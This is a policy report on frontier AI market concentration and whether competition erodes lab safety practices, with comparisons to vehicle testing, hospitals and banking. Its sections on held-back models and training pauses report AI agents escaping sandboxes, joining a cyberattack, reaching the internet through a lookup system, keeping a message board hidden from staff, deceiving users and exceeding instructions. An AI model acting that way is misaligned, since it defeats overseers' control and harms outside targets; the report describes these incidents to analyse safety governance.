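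Concentration has one advantage for a regulator that wants to rely less on what companies report. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

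## Whether the market for frontier models will stay contested

Government testers can examine every frontier lab only while there are few labs, and that number may change. If one lab pulls far ahead, racing becomes less worrying, and the main danger is a developer that nobody can check. If low-cost imitators stay a few months behind the leaders, no lab can slow down for long without losing its lead, and rules written for five companies will miss many capable models.

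### Why the market might concentrate

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a cost structure that favours large firms. Training a general model is a fixed cost, which a lab pays once however many people use the model. Adapting the model to a particular job costs much less, and answering each request costs very little. The same model can edit text, plan holidays and find bugs in code, so a lab can spread the training cost across many industries as well as many users.

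*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026, Minnesota Law Review) gives rough figures for OpenAI that show how much size matters. A training run costs about $1 billion. ChatGPT's 900 million users cost perhaps $5 billion a year to serve and bring in about $13 billion, or $14.44 per user. The table applies the same costs to smaller rivals.

| Users | Training cost per user | Serving cost per user | Total cost per user |
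|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | $1.11 | $5.56 | $6.67 |
| 300 million | $3.33 | $5.56 | $8.89 |
| 90 million | $11.11 | $5.56 | $16.67 |

The largest lab makes $7.78 on each user, while the smallest loses $2.22. A lab needs about 113 million users to break even.

The 900 million users bring in $8 billion more than they cost to serve, enough for eight labs to pay for a training run each. If a run cost $3 billion, the same money would support only two labs. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier training has roughly tripled every year, so a market of fixed size would support fewer and fewer labs. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it or training costs would grow faster. If the $8 billion tripled along with the cost of a run, it would still pay for eight runs.

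Price competition reduces the number of labs the market can support. If rivalry cut prices by a third and nobody bought more, the $8 billion would shrink to about $3.7 billion, enough for three labs. Falling prices are therefore good evidence of competition today and also a reason to expect fewer competitors later. Korinek and Vipra point out that on many digital platforms, newcomers rushed in and lost money for years until the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

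Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite conclusion from their figures, because $1 billion is small beside $13 billion of revenue. But the $1 billion covers only a single training run, not research and failed experiments. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 suggests that its real fixed costs are much higher, although part of that money pays for serving customers.

User data is a weaker force for concentration. In principle, a popular model collects more data, improves and becomes more popular still. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that labs now improve models largely by giving them problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and strengthening the reasoning that led to right answers. This requires good problems and simulated workplaces more than it requires users.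 User data could become important again if AI learns practical trades by directing people on the job.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The most worrying mechanism Korinek and Vipra describe is a feedback loop in research. The lab with the best internal model can use it to write code and run experiments, so it finishes the next model sooner, and that model speeds up its research again.

Suppose each doubling of a lab's capability takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. A rival follows the same path but starts three months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, the rival is a quarter of a doubling behind. When the leader completes its third, nine months later, the rival is a full doubling behind, even though it still trails by only three months.

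To keep its lead, a company has to use it in a way its rival can't copy. It might spend its higher profits on scarce chips, or keep its best model for its own researchers. A lead is also harder to keep if each advance is much harder to find than the last, because the leader then slows down first and the rival catches up.

AI does far more of this work now than when Korinek and Vipra wrote. They cited Google, which announced in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing of October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. But writing code is only part of research, and every leading lab has such tools, so all of them could speed up without any one getting further ahead.

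Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the loop by making labs share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. This conflicts with the case for a safe lead, and they acknowledge that openness carries safety risks.

### The fast-follower argument

Goldstein and Salib expect any lead to be short, because a fast follower can train nearly as good a model for much less money. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years and built a rival line cheaply. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that spends far less ends up only somewhat behind.

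Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, after a training run that cost just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

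However, better methods alone don't make a copy cheap within six months. If costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion run would still cost about $590 million half a year later. A follower therefore has to get most of its saving by settling for a weaker model. Early research at OpenAI suggested that the model may be just slightly weaker, since training a language model with a tenth of the computing power increases its prediction error by only about 12 per cent.

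But a small deficit matters more on long tasks. Suppose the leader's model gets 99 per cent of steps right, the follower's gets 98 per cent, and one mistake ruins the job. The leader completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and the follower 13 per cent. The fast-follower argument is therefore weaker for long, difficult projects than for routine work. AI research is one such project, so a follower could match the leader in most of the market and still fall behind in the research that produces the next model.

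### Newcomers with less to lose

A newcomer may also find it easier to enter because the public expects less of it. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent that will damage its reputation unless its AI meets a strict safety standard. In the model, a new company can avoid such damage more easily, so it can concentrate on performance and may need far less data to enter the market than the incumbent has.

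In a simplified version, the incumbent has 100 units of training data and uses 40 for safety, which leaves 60 for performance. A newcomer that uses only 10 for safety can match that performance with 70 units in total. The actual model uses linear regression, a much simpler technique than a language model, so it shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure the size of the effect in the AI industry.

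This result is uncomfortable for people who hope competition will make AI safer, because the market stays open partly because less careful firms can enter it. If the law required both companies to use 40 units for safety, the newcomer would also need 100 units, which would make its product safer but make it harder for the company to enter the market.

### Prices and turnover

Falling prices are the best evidence that the market is still contested. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Customers' bills may not have fallen as much, because AI agents use many more tokens for each task. If a job takes ten times as many tokens, its cost doubles even after an 80 per cent price cut.

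Leaders also change quickly. Large technology companies and specialised labs alike lose their places on the OECD's price-quality frontier within a few months.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which AI models businesses use. Their main source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They collected its published prices from July 2023 and its daily usage from January to December 2025, then matched most of that usage to model scores on an index combining eight tests. They also used Microsoft's records of business customers on its Azure cloud up to June 2025.

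The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of its usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. The cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what that ability had cost two years earlier. This price fell much more than the OECD's index because it is the lowest price for a fixed level of ability, while the index covers the whole market.

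Other findings favour the established labs. The number of companies offering closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, stayed at ten from April 2025. Open-weight models cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but their share of usage fell back to 25 per cent after rising from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August. Buyers evidently value something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or a familiar brand.

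Customers can switch models, but many rely mainly on one. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent in two years, but most of those firms still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think they were experimenting with the other models.

Buyers also seem to respond more to price when the product is identical. Demirer and colleagues compare companies that sell access to the same model and estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raises a seller's usage by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compares different models and finds that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. That comparison probably understates how much buyers care about price, since better models tend to cost more. Even so, it suggests that buyers don't yet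 treat models as interchangeable.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many are young technology firms, and programming makes up nearly half of recent usage. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, who may be more likely to stay with the leading provider out of habit.

### The frontier in late 2026

The lead was still changing hands in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October. Three weeks later it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's newest release, Gemini 4 Neon. No fourth company joined that group, so the rankings are evidence of rivalry among the leaders but provide little evidence about whether anyone else can join them.

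Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best open-weight models usually trail the leading models by about six months. That delay is short enough to limit what the leading developers can charge for most work.

Public rankings may understate the leaders' advantage, because labs don't make all their models publicly available. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Anthropic limited its Mythos models to a chosen group of companies for cybersecurity reasons, and the OECD warns that such arrangements can give those companies an unfair advantage and make them reluctant to change supplier. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests. If open-weight models trail the best public models by six months, and a lab uses its best model privately for three months, open-weight models trail the actual frontier by nine months. Trailing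 labs also can't learn from a model's answers while its developer keeps it private.

A lab may have good safety reasons to withhold a model and still gain a commercial advantage by using it internally.

### What a bust would do

The number of labs also depends on investors' patience. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) write in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that a stock-market crash in early November wiped out about $3 trillion. They expect slower construction to turn developers' attention to useful applications. How much a full bust would hurt the economy was still in dispute in late November, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean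 for the Economy* (2026).

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with the railways. After the American financial panic of 1893, many railway companies went bankrupt and bankers merged them into larger systems. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

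The same thing could happen in AI because the leading developers don't have equal reserves. Google can pay for training out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside money. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the large technology firms can survive short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the end. They may not need a formal merger to do so. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra describe similar deals by Amazon and Google, and think the rising cost of training helps explain them.

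Cheap open-weight models could limit the damage from a crash. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that they might survive one and support later innovation, much as railway track outlasted the companies that laid it. Somewhat encouragingly, Baker (2026) notes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that an index of Chinese AI shares fell by 40 per cent even as Chinese models gained users. But popularity doesn't fund new training runs, so a crash could leave plenty of good older models but very few firms able to build better ones.

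### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become and how much capital a developer needs.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application firms and companies that already reach many users |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
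| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialised fields | Low | Firms with valuable data and expertise in one field |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and large technology companies |

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four. According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the prices investors have put on the frontier labs.

Generic AI would be the hardest market to supervise because so many developers could build capable models. Big AI would be the easiest, but few rivals could check a leader's statements. Brent Crude AI might come closest to a race to the bottom because a few large producers would sell much the same product. Each would have little profit to spend on caution and could quickly lose customers by waiting.

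The market of late 2026 lies between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Frontier training needs enormous capital, and the leading models are close substitutes for one another in many jobs, but buyers still pay a large premium for particular models.

### Signs that the market is tipping

The clearest sign that the market is becoming less contested would be one lab staying in first place through several rounds of its rivals' releases. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year when the field was young. A lead of that length would be much stronger evidence now that several rivals release new models every few months.

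Prices would be another sign, because a lab can't keep charging a high price for an ability that its competitors also sell. If the price of a fixed level of ability stopped falling while the cost of providing it kept falling, the seller would probably have gained market power.

A growing delay before open-weight models catch up would undermine the fast-follower argument. The delay is best measured from the day a lab first uses a model internally, because a lab that withholds its best models can pull ahead while public rankings look close. Outsiders rarely know that date, so they could easily miss a growing delay unless labs had to disclose when internal use began.

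The failure of a small developer would be weak evidence that the market is becoming less contested, since three labs that keep overtaking one another can still compete hard. It would be far more serious if OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money and a large technology company took over its researchers and computing contracts.

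## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Three companies keep overtaking one another at the frontier, so their behavior can help test theories about how competition affects safety. If competition erodes safety, labs are likely to loosen their promises and shorten their tests as rivals catch up. If it improves safety, they are likely to copy one another's precautions. There were signs of both between April 2025 and November 2026.

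### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, that lets it adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It also requires them during development for models with Critical capability, which could open new routes to severe harm.

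OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

The clause has a reasonable basis, because strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent little harm if criminals can already get the same dangerous ability from a careless lab. But if safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and the careless lab at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be stricter. If every lab had the same clause, the most careless one would set the level for all of them. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled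 out this clause.

The same update loosened another rule for reasons with no obvious link to rivals. OpenAI moved persuasion, such as the spread of political disinformation, out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. Fortune describes this as a change from mandatory to voluntary testing. The framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

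Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The policy had set out the safeguards that each level of capability required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

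This episode supports the race-to-the-bottom view more directly than any other, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Still, a company might blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" that had served as marketing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the explanation from competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. Dropping the promise didn't by itself reduce what Anthropic spent on safety, since most of the promise's cost would have come only when the company's safeguards fell behind.

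The usual defence of the change is that a lab pausing alone would fall behind and barely reduce the overall risk. In Gan's model, one cautious lab among three lowers the risk of catastrophe noticeably but leaves it high, which suggests that the defence is partly right. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments again.

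### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", although Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in a public post on the day it took effect.

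*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

The coalition is strikingly broad, but its statement adds little evidence about competition because it judges conduct that was already public, and some signers have ties to other AI companies. The signers also don't all blame racing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). His warning is closer to a fear of a developer that nobody can check than to a concern about racing.

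Investors are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the center says the company presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Shareholders who paid that price would want fast growth even if the company had no rivals.

### Faster releases and shorter tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this pace as breakneck. On 18 November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, by Artificial Analysis's count.

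Google may have tested each of the four models for more than 12 days, since a lab can test several models at once. If the tests overlapped, each model could have spent eight weeks in testing. Many releases are also improved or smaller versions of the same system. OpenAI said in its April 2025 update that it could sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases.

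The evidence about testing time is more direct but older. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some recent models, when they had once had several months. The Decoder also notes reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests are quicker and that experts still carried out deeper checks. The shorter tests could therefore be due to competitive pressure, better tools, or both.

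Some insiders blame competition for making safety a lower priority. Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's account, but few people have worked at both companies.

### Models held back

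OpenAI also delayed a major product, Astra, that summer. It slowed work on the model on 7 August 2026 because OpenAI could not rule out that its skill at cyberattacks had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

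OpenAI's slowdown is good evidence that a lab under competitive pressure can keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Six months later, OpenAI slowed down alone without that help, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) doesn't invoke the escape clause about rivals.

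OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases, starting with a limited group of businesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict its Mythos models. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but another precedent was the US government's request in June that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

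On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

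This decision probably hurt OpenAI less than the delay to Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have disliked an agent that lied to them and exceeded its instructions. The timing was also convenient, as AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

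### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its agents attacked another company. Thousands of the agents had found a way out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

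OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent with no permission to use the internet had found that it could reach a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes this as a sign that the improvements made after July were insufficient. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the pause didn't affect ChatGPT or other public services.

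OpenAI's stated reason was that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models. It said the July work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of the burden probably came from the delay. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than three hours of OpenAI's planned computing budget for that year.

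Outside pressure could explain much of this caution. OpenAI announced the July pause just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down (TechSpot). By late September the threat of new rules looked weaker. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But by then OpenAI's agents had probed government websites, and another serious attack could have led to lawsuits.

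A shortage of chips may also have made slowing down easier, because chips freed from training could serve more subscribers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Both pauses followed accidents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to visible harm than that it prevents harm. Before July, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and its agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. Competitive pressure may have caused this gap in monitoring, or OpenAI may have misjudged the danger. Despite the pauses, OpenAI was still in the leading group in the November rankings.

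### Outside evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. In its post *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

About a month later, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce was a notable choice because in September it had publicly linked OpenAI's agents to attempted attacks on a cryptocurrency exchange and the Department of Education.

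OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic, though this looks like a race to the top, in which one lab adopts a precaution and its rival follows so as not to seem careless. OpenAI probably needed more than a month to negotiate with four organisations, so it may have begun before Anthropic's announcement. Both companies also had the same reason to act, because they had joined the White House's voluntary accord in late September, and Reuters reported in December that its members had until the end of the year to hire outside auditors.

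### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which reviewers grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and planning for extreme risks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest, and no company scored above a C+. The index found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

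In the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Ranks exaggerate such changes, since xAI's fall alone accounts for one of the two places Meta gained. xAI also changed owners that year.

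The companies in the closest race at the frontier earned the index's best grades in December, which doesn't fit the expectation that close rivals will be the most careless. But these companies can also afford large safety teams and detailed policies, which raise their grades on an index based largely on public evidence. The index may also undervalue other approaches. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

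The summer edition also describes labs following one another in dropping a restriction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and sought defence work. Labs can evidently copy a rival's looser rule as well as a stricter one, although government demand would have tempted each of them to seek this work anyway.

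### Staff and computing power

Figures for safety spending are harder to compare. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received anything close to that.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. If that activity took up 30 per cent of a lab's computing, the monitoring would increase the lab's total by only 6 per cent.

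北京商报 reports that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after finding that its own models had escaped from test environments three times. No other report confirms the number, which is a headcount rather than a share of the workforce. Because the transfers followed the escapes, the number is weak evidence of how many people Anthropic employed on safety beforehand.

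### Why these cases can't isolate competition

No one can observe how an AI lab would have acted without rivals, so it is hard to tell how much competition changed what it did. Suppose a lab cut its testing time from eight weeks to four in the year a rival caught up. If automated tests would have cut it to five weeks anyway, competition accounts for only one of the four weeks lost, but an observer could easily blame competition for all four.

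The leading labs can't serve as comparisons for one another either, because they face the same rivals and many of the same events. As models became better at hacking, OpenAI crossed a threshold that required it to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. GovAI notes that California, New York and the EU based rules partly on the companies' own safety frameworks, which may have made voluntary promises seem less necessary. Leadership and ownership also changed, as senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic prepared to sell shares.

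The public record is also selective. A company can win praise by announcing that it has shelved a model, but has little reason to announce that it rushed one. Outsiders may never hear of a quiet delay either. Counting the known cases on each side therefore can't show which effect is stronger.

### Records that would help

The most useful record would show how long each lab planned to test a model, written down before testing began, and how long it actually tested it. Researchers could then see whether labs cut tests short after a rival's surprise release. Three labs each releasing ten models a year would provide 30 cases annually, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

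Labs could also report the computing power and staff they devote to safety, using one definition so that monitoring, security and alignment research aren't mixed together. They would need to include models they delayed or abandoned without telling the public. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could collect the same figures from each if its agreements allowed.

A test may be shorter because it was rushed or because it was more efficient. To tell which, the records would also have to include the serious flaws found after release and whether a longer test would probably have found them.

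## What banking, airlines, vehicle testing and hospitals show

Competition's effect on safety is easier to measure in older industries than in AI, because older industries have many firms and long records of failures, and some of their firms face far more rivals than others. The results are mixed. New York garages with more rivals were more lenient in emissions tests, while English hospitals with more rivals saved more patients. Much of the difference seems to come from who bears the harm, what buyers can see, how firms set prices, and how much future profit a firm would lose by failing.

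| Industry | Who bears the harm | What buyers can see | Prices | More competition meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testing, New York | People who breathe the pollution | The test result, at once | Fixed | Laxer tests |
| Hospitals, England after 2006 | Patients | Some measures of quality, with a doctor's help | Fixed | Fewer deaths |
| Banking | Deposit insurers, borrowers and the wider economy | Little, and insured depositors need not look | Largely free | Mixed results |
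| Airlines, United States | Passengers, crew and the airline | Accidents, but not maintenance | Regulated, then free after 1978 | Not measured directly; less profitable airlines had more accidents |
| Frontier AI | Buyers, the lab and outsiders | Capability, but safety only poorly | Free | Unknown |

### Who bears the harm

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions systems for the state. A driver whose car fails may face an expensive repair, so drivers want lenient tests, but other people breathe the extra pollution that results. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less.

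*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra rival. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so slightly more than one in a hundred failing cars would have passed with one more rival nearby. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

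Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so could not lose customers, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Extra rivals made no clear difference to how leniently garages tested luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garage. New garages, which most needed customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because the number of rivals near a garage isn't random.

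Competition had the opposite effect on English hospitals. From 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) offered patients a choice of five hospitals and paid a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform covered them all, but it put little pressure on hospitals with no others nearby. After the reform, a 10 per cent lower HHI was associated with a 2.5 per cent lower death rate among heart attack patients, a drop of about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 per cent. Spending did not detectably rise. Gaynor and colleagues found no such pattern between 2001 and 2003, which makes it less likely that the hospitals' death rates were already following different trends.

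In the version published in 2013, heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

Vehicle-testing garages and hospitals both had fixed prices, so they competed by giving customers what they wanted, which was good care for patients and a passing result for drivers. The contrast suggests that competition protects people who can take their business elsewhere but may harm others.

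The hospital result is encouraging because heart attack patients didn't choose their hospital. Ambulances took them to the nearest one. Hospitals were competing for patients with planned operations, and the improvements they made to attract those patients apparently helped emergency patients too. Competition among AI labs could protect outsiders in the same way when the same improvement benefits both customers and outsiders. For example, an agent that follows its instructions more reliably is better for the customer and less likely to damage a stranger's computer system.

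Other safeguards do nothing for the customer. Refusing to help with a cyberattack protects only the victim, and a filter that also blocks harmless requests annoys paying customers. A lab that loosens such a filter pleases its customers but puts other people at risk, much as a garage does when it passes a car that pollutes too much.

The garage study may apply even more directly to the outside auditors that the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord call for. If a lab can choose its auditor and replace one that fails its model, auditors who compete for its business will have an incentive to be lenient.

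New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 garages' licences, but punishment alone did not remove this temptation. A test that was harder to cheat seems to have worked better. Mechanics could erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but this left some sensors showing as "not ready". The rules allowed two "not ready" sensors on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Each extra competing garage raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. For AI, this is a reason to use tests that labs and auditors can't easily game, and to have someone other than the lab choose the auditor.

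Competition doesn't always lead to misconduct when the people at risk aren't customers. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* links competitive pressure to higher safety spending and lower injury rates. Injured workers can claim compensation and their colleagues can leave, so employers bear part of the cost of injuries. People downwind of a polluting car can't put similar pressure on the garage that tested it.

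### Prices and what buyers can see

Fixed prices probably helped make competition among hospitals safer. Suppose a hospital receives £1,000 per patient, spends £800 on each and treats 100 patients, which leaves a surplus of £20,000. Better care would cost another £50 per patient. The hospital gains if this attracts at least 34 more patients, which is much more likely if it can draw them from other hospitals nearby. If hospitals set their own prices, a rival could charge £900 and save money on care that patients find hard to judge.

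When hospitals set or negotiate their own prices, competition can in theory raise or lower quality, and Gaynor and colleagues cite studies that found each effect. In England in 2003, when local health bodies still negotiated prices, death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals. By 2007 that pattern had reversed. The pricing system and patient choice changed together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

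American evidence suggests that the buyer's bargaining power also matters. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1999) studied heart attack patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which largely fixes what it pays for each type of treatment. Good hospitals attract patients from further away, which can distort measures of competition, so the paper used distance and other characteristics to predict which hospitals patients would choose, instead of using their actual choices.

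From 1991, patients in the quarter of areas with the least hospital competition had a death rate 1.46 percentage points higher than patients in the quarter with the most, and their treatment cost about 8 per cent more. Before 1991, competition had raised costs, and its effect on deaths was uncertain. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of health maintenance organisations, insurers that bargain with hospitals over price and treatment. Medicare patients seem to have benefited from the pressure these private insurers put on hospitals for their own members.

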